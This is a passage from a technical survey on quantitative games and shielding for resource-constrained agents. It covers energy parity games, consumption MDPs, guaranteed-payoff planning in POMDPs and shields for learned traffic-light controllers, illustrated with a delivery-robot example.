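The basic shield never forces the robot to deliver, because the robot can keep its credit safe by charging forever. An energy parity game adds a parity condition to the energy objective. The simplest case, a Büchi condition, requires the agent to visit certain states infinitely often. For the robot, this could mean going out into traffic again and again without running out of charge.

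Chatterjee and Doyen (2010), in *Energy Parity Games*, show that the agent may again need exponential memory. Their example is a loop of m states with the task at one point and a charger at another. The charger adds 1 unit per step, and travelling between the two points takes m − 1 moves in each direction, each using W units. The agent therefore has to charge 2(m − 1)W times before each round trip. With three states and W = 1,000,000, it has to count to four million.

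The agent never needs memory larger than m·d·W, where d is the number of priorities in the parity condition. The environment still needs no memory, and the least sufficient credit, if one exists, is still at most (m − 1)W. If the task is instead to visit certain states only finitely often, the agent can win with a positional strategy.

Although the agent may need so much memory, deciding whether some credit is enough remains in NP and coNP. The proof builds the agent's winning strategy from simpler ones, which for a Büchi condition are two positional strategies. The first keeps the credit safe: every cycle it allows either gains credit, or has a sum of zero and includes the task. The second reaches the task in at most m − 1 moves. Starting with (m − 1)W units, the agent proceeds as follows:

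1. It follows the first strategy while its credit is below 2(m − 1)W.
2. When its credit reaches that level, it follows the second strategy until it has visited the task.
3. It returns to step 1 with at least (m − 1)W units left.

If the credit never reaches the higher level, the agent eventually goes through only cycles with sum zero, and these include the task.

For the delivery robot, the first strategy is to charge and the second is to deliver. With three states and a largest weight of 5, the robot sets out whenever it has at least 20 units. If every road jams, it alternates between one charge and one delivery, as it did under the basic shield, but with a larger reserve. A shield already tracks the credit, so this strategy needs almost no extra memory in practice.

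A shield cannot detect that the robot has abandoned its task, because the robot could always deliver later. The designer can set a deadline instead. For example, if the robot hasn't delivered for 50 steps, the shield could take over, charge it to 5 units and send it out.

Combining the task with a long-run average can require infinite memory. Suppose the robot has to keep delivering forever while guaranteeing an average of 1. If every road jams, any strategy with finite memory keeps delivering at some minimum frequency, so its average stays below 1. The robot can reach 1 only by delivering less and less often. Chatterjee and Doyen prove that the decision problem is still in both NP and coNP. For systems without an opponent, *ω-Regular Energy Problems* (2022) gives algorithms and a free tool that search for an infinite run satisfying both an energy objective and repeated tasks.

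### When the agent cannot see its state

When an agent can't see the state directly, it receives an observation after each move, and several states can produce the same observation. It has to use its whole history to work out which states it might be in. Degorre, Doyen and colleagues studied energy games of this kind in *Energy and mean-payoff games with imperfect information* (2010). The agent may also be unable to see the weights, in which case it doesn't know its own credit.

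For a given starting credit, an algorithm can still decide whether the agent can survive. The agent keeps a table of the states it could be in and the lowest credit it could have in each. If the table has the same states as an earlier one, and every lowest credit is at least as high as it was then, the agent can safely repeat what it did after the earlier table. Every surviving run reaches such a point, by the same property of lists of whole numbers as before, so the algorithm only has to search a finite tree.

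If the starting credit is unknown, no algorithm can decide in general whether some finite credit would be enough. The proof uses another game based on two-counter programs. The agent observes nothing and must list the steps of a run, starting again each time the program halts. The environment secretly checks one counter at a time. It can take at least 1 unit from the agent for each run that contains a mistake, and 1 unit per step from a run that never ends. If the program halts, the agent can list the correct run repeatedly, and a finite credit covers the temporary losses during the checks. If the program doesn't halt, the agent must make infinitely many mistakes or list a run that never ends, so no finite credit is enough.

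This problem doesn't arise if the agent sees every weight, because it then knows its credit and is uncertain only about the state. A solver can then build an ordinary energy game in which each state is a set of possible original states. This game is much larger, since m states have 2ᵐ − 1 non-empty subsets, but value iteration can solve it.

### Agents that refuel only at certain states

Many vehicles fill up at a station rather than regaining energy gradually. Blahoudek and colleagues (2020) model them as consumption MDPs in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*. Each action uses zero or more units of the resource, and the store refills only in refuelling states, where it returns to full capacity. If the delivery robot refuels completely at the dock and gains nothing on the road, a delivery uses at most 5 units, so any capacity of at least 5 is enough.

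Full refills make the calculation easier because a visit to a station erases all earlier losses. A solver can find how much the agent needs to stay safe by computing how much it needs to reach the next station in the worst case, which is a shortest-path problem. If a full store at some station is not enough to reach another, the solver removes that station from the list and repeats the calculation. The number of repetitions depends on the number of stations, not the size of the store.

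Blahoudek and colleagues' algorithm also ensures that the agent reaches a goal with probability one. It runs in time polynomial in the number of digits of the capacity, and no such algorithm is known for energy models with gradual recharging.

*Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2023) extends this method to partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent receives observations instead of seeing the state. The agent has to reach a goal with probability one, at the lowest expected cost, without ever running out of the resource. It knows its resource level and whether it is at a station. If the gauge is slightly inaccurate, the designer can subtract its largest possible error from each reading.

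The shield tracks the current resource level and the set B of states the agent could be in. For each set B and action a, it stores one threshold τ(B, a) and allows a if the level is at least that threshold. For example, suppose the robot uses 1 unit per step, the dock is either two or five steps ahead on the same road, and the robot can reach it only by driving on. Driving on then needs 5 units.

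The shield keeps the agent from running out of the resource and from entering a trap, a situation from which no safe policy reaches the goal with probability one. Ajdarów and colleagues call a shield exact if it does both and still allows every safe policy that reaches the goal with probability one. However, a policy that obeys the shield may postpone the goal forever, for example by driving back and forth between two stations.

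### Why the shield ignores the size of probabilities

Both requirements depend on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. For the requirement that the agent never run out of fuel, almost-sure safety is the same as sure safety, because any run that exhausts the fuel does so after finitely many steps, and those steps have a positive probability. The shield must therefore prevent them even if that probability is one in a million.

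An agent that can safely keep repeating an action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success will almost surely succeed eventually. In a game, the environment could make every attempt fail, so the agent would never reach its goal. The shield therefore protects the resource against the worst case, but treats outcomes as random when it checks that the goal is reachable.

### Building the shield from guesses

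The solver turns the POMDP into a larger consumption MDP. Each state of this MDP pairs a set B of possible POMDP states with a guess of the true one. The guess follows a possible path of the original model and becomes empty if it no longer fits the observations. The solver gives all possible next pairs equal probability, since the original probabilities don't matter here.

The construction uses guesses that the agent cannot check, but each has some chance of being right, and a correct guess can lead the agent to its goal. If a guess fails, the agent can refuel and guess again, and repeating this indefinitely brings it to the goal with probability one. The solver therefore looks for the lowest resource level from which the agent can safely reach the goal with positive probability.

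This reasoning is valid only if the agent can still reach the goal after a wrong guess. In an example from Ajdarów and colleagues, the agent first moves to one of two states, p or q, which it can't tell apart. One action is right in p and the other in q. The right action leads to a station from which the agent can reach the goal, while the wrong one leads to a station it can never leave. The agent can't tell these stations apart either. In the enlarged model, a policy can use the guess to always choose the matching action, so the solver finds a safe route to the goal that doesn't exist in the original model.

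The solver removes such false routes by repeating three steps:

1. It computes the lowest sufficient level for every pair, using the algorithm of Blahoudek and colleagues.
2. It finds every refuelling set B for which some guess has no sufficient level.
3. It removes the option to refuel from all pairs with that set and returns to step 1, unless there was nothing to remove.

In the example, the set of two stations fails because the agent can never reach the goal from one of them. Once the solver removes refuelling there, the agent could run out before it reaches the goal, so the starting level becomes infinite and the shield allows no action.

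When the repetition ends, every guess within the same set has the same lowest sufficient level, L(B). To compute τ(B, a), the solver considers every state s in B and every set B′ that the agent could hold after action a. If the action uses C units in s, the agent needs

- C + L(B′) units if s is not a station and this sum is within the capacity,
- 0 units if s is a station and the sum is within the capacity,
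- an infinite amount otherwise.

The number τ(B, a) is the largest of these amounts. Ajdarów and colleagues prove that this shield is exact, and that the agent can meet both requirements if and only if the shield allows at least one action at the start. The running time is exponential in the number of states, because there may be exponentially many sets, but polynomial in the number of digits of the capacity.

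### Joining the shield to a planner

Ajdarów and colleagues use the planning algorithm POMCP to look for the lowest-cost route, because the shield doesn't do this. Before each decision, POMCP simulates many possible futures and builds a tree of actions and observations. It then chooses the action with the lowest estimated average cost.

Their program, FiPOMDP, also stores the resource level and the set of possible states at each point in the tree. It considers only allowed actions, both in the simulations and in the final choice. If the shield checked only the final choice, the cost estimates would include futures in which the agent takes forbidden actions.

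The number of simulations affects the quality of the plan but not its safety. As the number grows, the probability of choosing an optimal action for a fixed horizon tends to one. The same shield works with any other planner or learning algorithm that tracks the resource level and the set of possible states.

Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) combine shields with deep reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. In their experiments, agents that had first learned with a shield remained safe after the researchers switched it off, though without a formal guarantee.

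### Experiments with a tiger, a submarine and an electric car

Ajdarów and colleagues compared FiPOMDP with the same planner without a shield on three kinds of problem.

- **Tiger.** The agent has to open one of two doors, with a treasure behind one and a tiger behind the other. It can listen for the tiger, but what it hears is correct with a probability of only 0.85 in the simple version and 0.6 in the fuzzy one. Listening uses 1 unit from a store of 10, and each time the agent refuels, the tiger and the treasure swap places with probability 0.2. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Shortest Path with Energy Constraints in POMDPs*, had introduced an earlier version of this test.
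- **Submarine.** An underwater vehicle crosses a grid with a faulty position sensor. A strong move uses 2 units and always goes in the chosen direction, while a weak move uses 1 unit but may drift sideways. Its capacity is between 12 and 20 units, depending on the grid.
- **Electric car.** A car drives through Manhattan between 42nd and 116th Street, with real one-way streets and charging stations. Its energy use depends on traffic, which it cannot observe directly.

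The averages in the table come from 1,000 runs for each tiger problem and 100 runs for each of the others.

| Problem | States | Never ran out, with / without shield | Reached the goal, with / without shield | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, simple | 8 | 100% / 99.9% | 99.5% / 99.4% | under 1 s |
| Tiger, fuzzy | 8 | 100% / 86.8% | 57.3% / 48.5% | under 1 s |
| Submarine, 8 × 8 | 64 | 100% / 61% | 98% / 60% | 11 s |
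| Submarine, 12 × 12 | 144 | 100% / 8% | 92% / 7% | 77 s |
| Submarine, 16 × 16 | 256 | 100% / 4% | 87% / 3% | 215 s |
| Submarine, 20 × 20 | 400 | 100% / 6% | 87% / 5% | 494 s |
| Electric car | 22,434 | 100% / 99% | 50% / 56% | 65 s |

The shielded agent never ran out of its resource, as the proof guarantees. On the submarine grids it also reached the goal far more often, because the shield kept the planner away from routes that would leave it without fuel. The comparison is not entirely even, because the unshielded planner did not track its resource level. The researchers only treated running out as a breakdown from which it could never reach the goal. An unshielded planner that tracked its level might have done better.

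The electric car model has 56 times as many states as the largest submarine grid, but computing its shield took about an eighth of the time. The likely reason is that the car's position is observable and only the traffic level (low, medium or peak) is hidden, so each observation leaves at most three possible states. With hidden information, computation time therefore depends more on how many states share an observation than on the total number of states.

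The car was also the only problem on which the unshielded planner reached the goal more often, in 56 of 100 runs compared with 50 of 100 with the shield. Ajdarów and colleagues explain that the unshielded planner took a faster route with a small risk of running out, while the shield forced a slower but safe one. The explanation is plausible, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

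## Keeping a floor while maximising expected reward

A shield restricts the agent to safe actions but doesn't rank them. The delivery robot could satisfy its shield by charging forever, even though deliveries earn more when most roads are clear. A designer with traffic data can pose a harder problem, which is to find a strategy with the highest expected reward among those that keep the credit at or above zero on every run. The floor must hold even if the environment acts as an opponent that can make any move, while the expected reward is calculated assuming the environment follows known probabilities.

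### What the floor costs the robot

Suppose one in ten roads jams. As the first section showed, a robot that always delivers then earns about 1.24 units per step, compared with 1 for charging, but its total reward falls without limit if the jams persist.

Now let the robot deliver whenever it has at least 5 units and charge otherwise. Its credit never goes negative, because it makes only moves that the shield allows. To find the cost of this rule, let q be the probability that a robot that keeps delivering ever returns to the dock with less credit than it has now. Either the next road jams and it loses 1 unit, or it gains 3 units and later loses 4, one at a time. Therefore

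q = 0.1 + 0.9q⁴,

which gives q ≈ 0.1001. A robot with 5 units has about a one-in-ten chance of ever having to charge again, and the expected number of further charges is q/(1 − q) ≈ 0.11. If it starts with nothing, it charges five times first, so it makes about 5.11 charges in an endless run. Each charge earns 0.24 less than a step spent on deliveries. The floor therefore costs the robot about 1.2 units in total, and its long-run average is still 1.24.

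Capping the battery makes the loss in reward permanent. If the cap is 5 and any excess is discarded, the robot has to charge after every jam, however many clear roads came before. It then earns 2.7 units in 2.2 steps on average, or about 1.23 per step, counting rewards that don't fit in the battery.

### When the floor lowers the average for good

The robot gives up so little reward because it can always rebuild its reserve. *Optimizing the Expected Mean Payoff in Energy Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Kučera and Novotný, 2016) gives general conditions under which this works. In the paper's model, every move has separate numbers for the resource and the reward, so a robot could guard its battery while earning a fee for each parcel.

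The first condition is that the agent can reach every state from every other. The second is that the model is pumpable, meaning that wherever the agent can stay safe, it has a safe strategy that raises its credit above any level with probability one. The best expected average is then the same from every safe start, and some strategy achieves it. A linear program finds this average by choosing how often to make each move, subject to the credit not falling on average. The agent follows the solution while its credit is high, switches to the pumping strategy (charging, in the robot's case) when its credit gets low, and switches back once it has enough.

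If the best plan only breaks even on the resource, the agent may have to pump the resource to a higher level each time. Brázdil and colleagues raise this level slowly enough that the fraction of time spent pumping tends to zero. The optimal strategy may therefore need infinite memory, but finite-memory strategies can get arbitrarily close to optimal.

The floor from the first section that rises by 1 unit per step shows what happens without pumping. On the shifted weights (0 for charging, +1 or −4 for a delivery), delivering needs 7 units, and a robot with less has to charge forever, because charging no longer adds to its credit. If it starts with exactly 7, this happens with probability 4/9, so its expected average is

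5/9 × 1.24 + 4/9 × 1 ≈ 1.13.

With 17 units at the start, the probability drops to 2.7% and the expected average rises to 1.23.

The floor reduces the achievable reward most when no strategy can raise the credit on average. Suppose the charger is broken, the robot can wait at the dock with weight 0, three roads in four jam, and a customer pays 1 euro per parcel. A delivery then leaves the credit unchanged on average, so the linear program's solution is to deliver all the time, earning one euro every 2.75 steps. But a quantity that moves up and down at random with no upward trend eventually falls to any given level. With probability one, the robot's credit reaches 4 and the robot has to wait forever, so its best safe average is zero euros, whatever credit it starts with. Brázdil and colleagues prove that in all such cases, almost every safe run settles into a pattern where the agent always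 has the same credit when it returns to the same state.

If either condition fails, there may be no best strategy. For example, suppose a robot can charge for as long as it likes before moving permanently to a better-paid district, where a low reserve would force it into a safe but poorly paid job. Each extra charge makes being forced into that job less likely, so whenever the robot leaves, it would have done better to leave later.

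When both conditions hold, computing the best average is about as hard as solving energy games. In general, an algorithm can approximate it to within any error ε in time polynomial in the size of the model, the largest weight and 1/ε. Deciding whether the best average is at least x or at most x − ε is PSPACE-hard.

### Beyond worst-case synthesis

A designer may want a minimum long-run average on every run as well as a high expected one. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013), in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, call this problem beyond worst-case synthesis. The designer supplies a game, a model of how the environment usually behaves, and two thresholds μ < ν. The task is to find a finite-memory strategy whose payoff exceeds μ on every play and whose expected payoff exceeds ν if the environment follows the model.

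Suppose the robot has to guarantee an average above 0.5 and achieve an expected average above 1.2. Neither of its positional strategies works, because always charging has an expected average of 1 and always delivering has a worst case of −1/3. Choosing at random doesn't help either, since the robot might happen to deliver every time. The solution that Bruyère and colleagues propose needs memory and alternates between two phases:

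1. For K steps, play the strategy with the best expected average and add up the rewards.
2. If the average over these steps is above μ, start phase 1 again. Otherwise, play the best worst-case strategy for L steps first.

For the robot, it is easier to let K count deliveries. If all K deliveries jam, the robot loses K units in 3K steps, and 5K + 1 charges bring the average for the whole period above 0.5. Every period then averages more than 0.5 and has a bounded length, so every play does too. The table shows the effect of a longer first phase:

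| Deliveries K | Charges L in a recovery | Probability of needing a recovery | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10% | 1.1852 |
| 5 | 26 | 0.86% | 1.2332 |
| 10 | 51 | 0.16% | 1.2372 |
| 20 | 101 | 0.006% | 1.2381 |

Without any guarantee, the best possible average is also 1.2381 to four decimal places. Recoveries get longer in proportion to K, but the probability of needing one falls exponentially. This holds in general, with L polynomial in K. *Expectations or Guarantees?* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2014), an exposition of these results, describes the worst-case guarantee as coming "almost for free". Usually no finite-memory strategy is best, because a larger K still raises the average slightly.

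A guaranteed average doesn't ensure that the robot's starting credit is enough. The total grows over each period but can fall by K + 4 units within it, so the strategy with K = 10 needs 14 units at the start.

### Parts of the graph the agent has to leave

In a larger game, the agent also has to decide which states to stay in. An end component is a set of states where the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other, if the environment follows its probabilities. With probability one, a run eventually stays in an end component, so only end components affect the expected average.

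Bruyère and colleagues call an end component winning if the agent can keep its average above μ without leaving it, whatever the environment does with moves that have positive probability. A losing component may have an excellent expected average, but a strategy with finite memory cannot stay throughout it forever without risking the guarantee. The algorithm therefore works as follows:

1. It shifts the weights so that μ = 0, and removes every state from which the agent cannot guarantee an average above zero.
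2. It finds the largest winning components, which do not overlap, so there are at most as many as there are states.
3. It sets all weights outside them to zero and computes the best expected average in the resulting MDP.
4. It answers yes if this average exceeds ν, adjusted for the shift.

The robot's whole graph is a single winning component for any μ below 1, because charging guarantees an average of 1.

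The traffic data may give probability zero to an event that the game allows, such as a closed bridge. If this happens, the agent switches permanently to its worst-case strategy. This protects the guarantee without lowering the expected average, since the event never occurs if the model is right.

Only the first two steps need a solver for mean-payoff games. The combined problem is therefore in both NP and coNP, like the threshold problem alone, and a polynomial-time algorithm for either problem would give one for the other.

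### Reaching a target within a budget

Combining the two is harder when the agent has to reach a target before a running total, such as travel time, exceeds a limit. Bruyère and colleagues give the example of a commuter who has to arrive within 60 minutes. Driving takes 33 minutes on average, but heavy traffic can make the commuter late. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. A better plan is to try the train, then go home and cycle if it is delayed three times in a row. This takes about 37½ minutes on average and always less than an hour, but the commuter has to count the delays.

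The solver finds such a plan by copying each state once for every cost the agent may have run up so far, up to the budget. It removes the copies from which the agent can no longer be sure of arriving within the budget, then minimises the expected cost over the rest. This works because a finite graph can represent every strategy that keeps to the budget. No comparable graph is known for mean payoff, so that case needs the two alternating phases.

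| Payoff | Worst case alone | Expected value alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean payoff | in NP and coNP | polynomial | in NP and coNP |
| Cost of reaching a target | polynomial | polynomial | pseudo-polynomial; NP-hard |

In both rows, positional strategies are enough for either requirement alone, while the combination can need pseudo-polynomial memory.

### A guaranteed payoff when the state is hidden

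Chatterjee and colleagues developed their rule for discounted floors, described in the section on shields, to solve what they call guaranteed payoff optimisation. The problem is to find the policy for a POMDP that has the highest expected discounted sum among those that achieve a discounted sum of at least t on every run.

Their mining robot, also from that section, shows how the floor changes the best policy. The ore is the first type with probability 0.9, and the slower method succeeds with probability 0.6 per attempt on either type.

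| Policy | Expected payoff | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|
| use the method for the first type | 45 | 0 |
| try the slower method twice, then the sensor | 37 | 6.25 |
| try the slower method once, then the sensor | 35 | 12.5 |
| use the sensor at once | 25 | 25 |

The first policy is best without a floor, but any floor above zero rules it out and limits the expected payoff to 37.5. Raising the floor to 5 lowers that limit by only another half unit. The expected payoff lost by imposing a floor can therefore rise in jumps, depending on which policies the floor rules out.

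To choose an action, the agent needs both its belief (a probability for each possible state) and the remaining floor. For example, the slower method works equally well on both types of ore, so a failure leaves the belief unchanged. But with an initial floor of 5, the remaining floor is 10 after one failure and 20 after two. Another attempt guarantees 12.5, so it is allowed after the first failure but not after the second.

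The floor itself depends only on the set B of states that have positive probability. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore turn the POMDP into a game whose states are such sets. The agent chooses an action a, an opponent chooses the observation o, and the best guaranteed payoff x(B) satisfies

x(B) = max over a of min over o of [r(B, a) + λx(B′)],

where r(B, a) is the reward, λ is the discount factor and B′ is the set after a and o. For the mining robot, x = 25 at the start, because it can use the sensor.

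The solver needs only the sets that can occur. The method assumes the agent can observe its rewards. Without this assumption, computing the exact values is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem about discounted sums, though the agent can still safely use lower bounds.

The second stage is a planner called G-POMCP, which extends the tree search POMCP from the previous section. Like FiPOMDP, it considers only allowed actions, but it tracks the remaining floor instead of a resource level. POMCP approximates beliefs with random samples, which may miss an unlikely state. G-POMCP updates B separately and exactly, so the floor holds no matter how poor the samples are. With more and deeper simulations, the expected payoff approaches the highest value that the floor permits, provided the beliefs are accurate.

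Chatterjee and colleagues tested the planner on their mining robot, on a robot that collects rock samples with an imprecise sensor, and on one that moves through a hallway with traps:

| Problem | Average payoff with a low floor | Average payoff with a high floor | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining robot | 44.7 (floor 0) | 25 (floor above 12.5) | 44% |
| Rock samples | 15.7 (floor 0 to 6) | 11.3 (floor above 6.5) | 28% |
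| Hallway | 7,137 (floor 0) | 6,161 (floor 5,150) | 14% |

For floors between 1 and 12, the mining robot averaged about 36, consistent with the calculation above. The hallway figures are less certain because they come from as few as 20 runs per floor. The rock-sample problem has 10,207 states and took about three minutes to prepare, and each decision took 0.8 seconds. The hallway has 2,039 states and took 2 seconds to prepare, but each decision took 1.3 seconds.

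### A floor that holds with a chosen probability

A designer who finds these losses too high can accept a small risk. Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018), in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, maximise the expected payoff among policies whose payoff is at least τ with probability at least 1 − α. A risk bound of α = 0 requires the payoff to be at least τ with probability one.

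With τ = 5 and α = 0.1, the mining robot may use the method for the first type straight away, since it fails with probability exactly 0.1. Accepting this risk raises the robot's expected payoff from 37 to 45. With α = 0.05, its best policy randomises. It uses that method with probability one half and otherwise tries the slower method twice before using the sensor, for an expected payoff of 41. The best policy without random choices tries the slower method once and then the method for the first type. Its expected payoff is only 39, and its risk is 0.04, below the permitted 0.05.

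The algorithm, RAMCP, also builds on POMCP. Whenever a simulated run reaches τ, RAMCP adds its history to a second tree, for which it computes the exact beliefs and probabilities. Each point h in this tree has an upper bound U(h) on the lowest risk achievable from there. The bound is 1 for unexplored points and 0 at the end of a successful run. For an action a at h, it is

U(h, a) = 1 − Σ p(o)(1 − U(hao)),

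where p(o) is the probability of observation o, and hao is the point reached after a and o. U(h) is the smallest such bound over all actions. As the search finds more successful runs, the bounds fall.

RAMCP then solves a linear program on the second tree to set the probability of each action. It samples an action, observes the result, and updates both the remaining payoff threshold and the risk it may still take. If the search stops early with a bound u at the root, the probability of missing τ is at most the larger of u and α. When u exceeds α, RAMCP uses the lowest-risk policy it has found. The software can detect this and warn the operator that the requested guarantee no longer applies.

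In tests on a maze where robots performed risky tasks, random choices made a large difference:

| Maze | Risk bound α | Average payoff without random choices | Average payoff with random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67,584 states | 0.41 | 645.0 | 1,166.8 |
| 7,680 states | 0.3 | 107.5 | 695.8 |

Tightening the risk bound generally lowered the average payoff, with exceptions on the larger problems, where the planner had too little time to search thoroughly. It had 5 seconds for the first decision and 0.1 seconds for each later one, and computing exact beliefs took much of this time.

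### Are worst-case floors too cautious?

A floor that must hold on every run can rule out a valuable action because of a very unlikely event. Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues (2015) accept in *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* that strategies designed for a hostile environment can be "overcautious". They also note that maximising the expected payoff gives no guarantee if an unlikely event occurs or the probabilities are based on unreliable data.

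They respond by setting the floor below the best possible guarantee and using the remaining freedom to raise the expected average. In their example, the safest strategy guarantees an average of 1, while the strategy with the best expected average achieves 54/29 (about 1.86) but has a worst case of 0. A combined strategy can keep every run's average above 1/3 and bring the expected average arbitrarily close to 54/29.

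This reply is convincing when the agent can make up its losses and has plenty of time. If the delivery robot has 4 units, ignoring its floor gains it about a quarter of a unit over an endless run but carries a 10% risk that its credit goes negative, which few operators would accept. The mining robot, however, cannot undo a wrong choice, and discounting reduces the value of later rewards, so a floor of 5 lowers its expected payoff by 18%. Whether that is too much depends on how bad a payoff of zero would be, which the model does not specify.

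A milder relaxation is to require the minimum average only with probability one. Brenguier and colleagues report that the combined problem for mean payoff can then be solved in polynomial time. The delivery robot could deliver every time, since its average is 1.24 with probability one. But this relaxation doesn't help with a floor on the running total, because almost-sure safety is the same as sure safety there, as the previous section explained. To get a higher expected reward in that case, the designer has to accept a nonzero probability of falling below the floor.

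## What changes when the agent is a learned, random policy

A learned policy resembles neither player of a quantitative game. It doesn't follow the solver's strategy, because training never uses the game, and it isn't an opponent, because training pushes it towards high reward. It also draws its actions at random, so it can choose different actions in the same state with the same credit.

This does not affect the floor, because the credit-based shield works however the agent chooses among the allowed actions. It matters when a designer asks how often the shield will interfere, how much reward the shielded policy will earn, or whether the policy needs a shield at all. The answers depend on how the designer models the policy.

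### The learned policy as an opponent

In 2019, Avni, Bloem and colleagues, in *Run-Time Optimization for Learned Controllers Through Quantitative Games*, treated the learned controller as the shield's opponent. In each round of their game, the controller proposes an action, the shield keeps or replaces it, and chance picks the next state with known probabilities. The shield has two costs. The performance cost P measures how badly the system is doing, and the interference cost I is typically 1 for each replaced action. The shield minimises the expected long-run average of

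βI + (1 − β)P,

where the designer chooses the weight β between 0 and 1, and the controller tries to maximise the same quantity. Small automata compute the costs, so a cost can depend on the past. For example, replacing two actions in a row can cost more than replacing two separate ones.

Avni and colleagues combine the costs into a single weighted sum because nobody has a general algorithm for games that involve chance and two separate average costs. With a single sum, positional strategies suffice, so the shield is a table that gives one action for each state and proposal.

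Suppose we treat the delivery robot's policy as an opponent, one road in ten jams, and the performance cost is the negative of the reward. The opponent always proposes charging, which earns 1 unit per step, while deliveries earn 1.24. Replacing every proposal with a delivery gains 0.24 per step but requires one interference every 2.1 steps, which is worthwhile if β is below 1/3.

Suppose the real policy proposes charging only three times in ten. It earns 1.20 per step without the shield, and the shield should replace its charges only if β is below 0.22. This limit is lower than the one for an opponent because the real policy will soon deliver anyway, whereas the opponent would charge forever. At β = 0.3, the shield designed for an opponent replaces every charge, although leaving the policy alone would give a better combined score.

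### Traffic lights with a shield

Avni and colleagues tested their shields on simulated traffic lights. The controller, which ran two junctions in most tests, was a neural network they had trained for about an hour and a half to keep queues and waiting times short. Each junction had its own shield, which received only the number of cars waiting in each of four directions, up to a limit. The shield's performance penalty was the difference between the number of cars waiting north–south and the number waiting east–west. The shield's table had 2,592 entries and took about 60 kilobytes, compared with 3 megabytes for the controller.

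For most values of β, the shield replaced well under 10% of the controller's actions, and at β = 0.5 and above it never interfered. When β was small, it interfered often and increased total waiting time, because its simple rule performed worse than the trained network. At β = 0.4, it reduced waiting time even in the kind of traffic the controller had trained on. In rush-hour traffic, which the controller had not seen in training, a shield that gave priority to the busier direction helped for most values of β below 0.7.

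Another test used six controllers, each trained with a different share of through traffic, from 65% to 90%. Without a shield, the controller trained at 90% did better than the one trained at 65% even when the actual share was 65%. With a shield, the differences between controllers were much smaller. In a further test, a poorly trained controller got stuck halfway through the simulation and held the main road's light on red. The shield kept traffic flowing with only 20 replacements.

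These results show that a small shield can correct a large controller, but they don't establish a floor on reward. The shield is optimal only for an expected average in a simplified model, and Avni and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee performance in the real system. They also call the adversarial controller "a crude abstraction", because the controller and the shield usually have similar aims. Even with a perfect model, a shield that optimises an average may let the robot deliver with 4 units in reserve.

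### The learned policy as part of the environment

The alternative is to describe the policy by probabilities. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) includes the controller's next proposal in the state and estimates how likely each proposal is. The shield is then the only player with choices, so the game becomes an MDP.

This makes the shield much faster to compute. For a junction modeled with up to 9 cars in each direction, the game solver took 632 seconds and the MDP solver took 0.16. At 10 cars the game solver exceeded its limit of 900 seconds, while the MDP solver handled 30 cars in 15 seconds. Part of the difference may come from the software, since the solvers use different algorithms and the MDP solver is an established tool. Pranger and colleagues report that both kinds of shield performed equally well.

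The shield updates its probability estimates while the system runs. For each state and action, it stores a count for every possible outcome and estimates the outcome's probability as its share of the total. After each observation, it multiplies the counts for that state and action by a factor below 1, so that old observations gradually lose influence, and adds 1 to the count of the outcome that occurred. In an example with 162 possible outcomes, initial counts of 1 and a factor of 0.9, one observation raises the estimate for the observed outcome to 1.9/146.8, or about 1.3%, and leaves each of the others at about 0.6%. At regular intervals, the program computes a new shield from the current estimates. If queues have grown longer than the model allows, it also enlarges the model.

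Pranger and colleagues report that shields cut waiting times by orders of magnitude in two traffic simulations. In the first, traffic on one road rose to 65% of all cars after 500 seconds. In the second, a blocked highway sent cars through side streets in Helsinki, where six junctions had shields. The comparison favors the shields somewhat, at least in the first simulation, where the controller was a fixed timer that switched every 20 seconds. Pranger and colleagues left tests on controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning to future work.

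### What a good average says about the floor

If the policy and the environment both follow known probabilities, one can calculate how likely the policy is to break the floor without a shield. Take a robot that always delivers, and let q again be the probability that it ever returns to the dock with less credit than it has now. For a jam probability of p, the earlier equation becomes

q = p + (1 − p)q⁴.

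A robot at the dock with 5 units breaks the floor if its credit ever drops to 4 and a further jam later takes it below 4. Each drop has probability q, so the risk is q². With c units at the dock, where c is at least 4, the risk is q^(c − 3).

| Jam probability | Average reward per step | Risk from 5 units | Risk from 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.24 | 1.0% | 0.00001% |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 6.4% | 0.007% |
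| 0.5 | 0.40 | 30% | 1.4% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, the robot's average reward is above zero with probability one, so the almost-sure guarantee for mean payoff holds. But its cumulative reward falls below the floor in one run in a hundred.

In the last row, a delivery changes the credit by zero on average, so the expected credit at the dock stays at 5 after any number of deliveries, provided we keep counting after the credit goes negative. The long-run average change per delivery is also zero with probability one. By both measures the robot's credit is steady, yet it falls below the floor with probability one because it has no upward trend.

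Random choices by the agent can lower the risk of falling below the floor, but any positive risk rules out both a sure and an almost-sure guarantee. If the robot delivers with probability 0.7 and otherwise charges, its risk starting from 5 units with a jam probability of 0.1 falls from 1% to 0.5%. If it delivers only once in a thousand visits to the dock, the risk is about one in a hundred million, which is still positive.

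### Masking the forbidden actions

Because a sure guarantee depends only on which actions are possible, the shield must set the probability of every forbidden action to exactly zero. The simplest way to do this is masking, which removes the forbidden actions and rescales the others so that their probabilities add up to one. If the policy gives action a the probability μ(a), and the forbidden actions have total probability p, each allowed action gets

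μ(a)/(1 − p).

Suppose the robot at the dock delivers with probability 0.7, charges with probability 0.2 and waits with probability 0.1. With 4 units in reserve, the shield blocks delivery, so the robot charges with probability 2/3 and waits with probability 1/3. With 5 units or more, the shield changes nothing. A shield that resamples from the policy until the action is allowed has the same effect.

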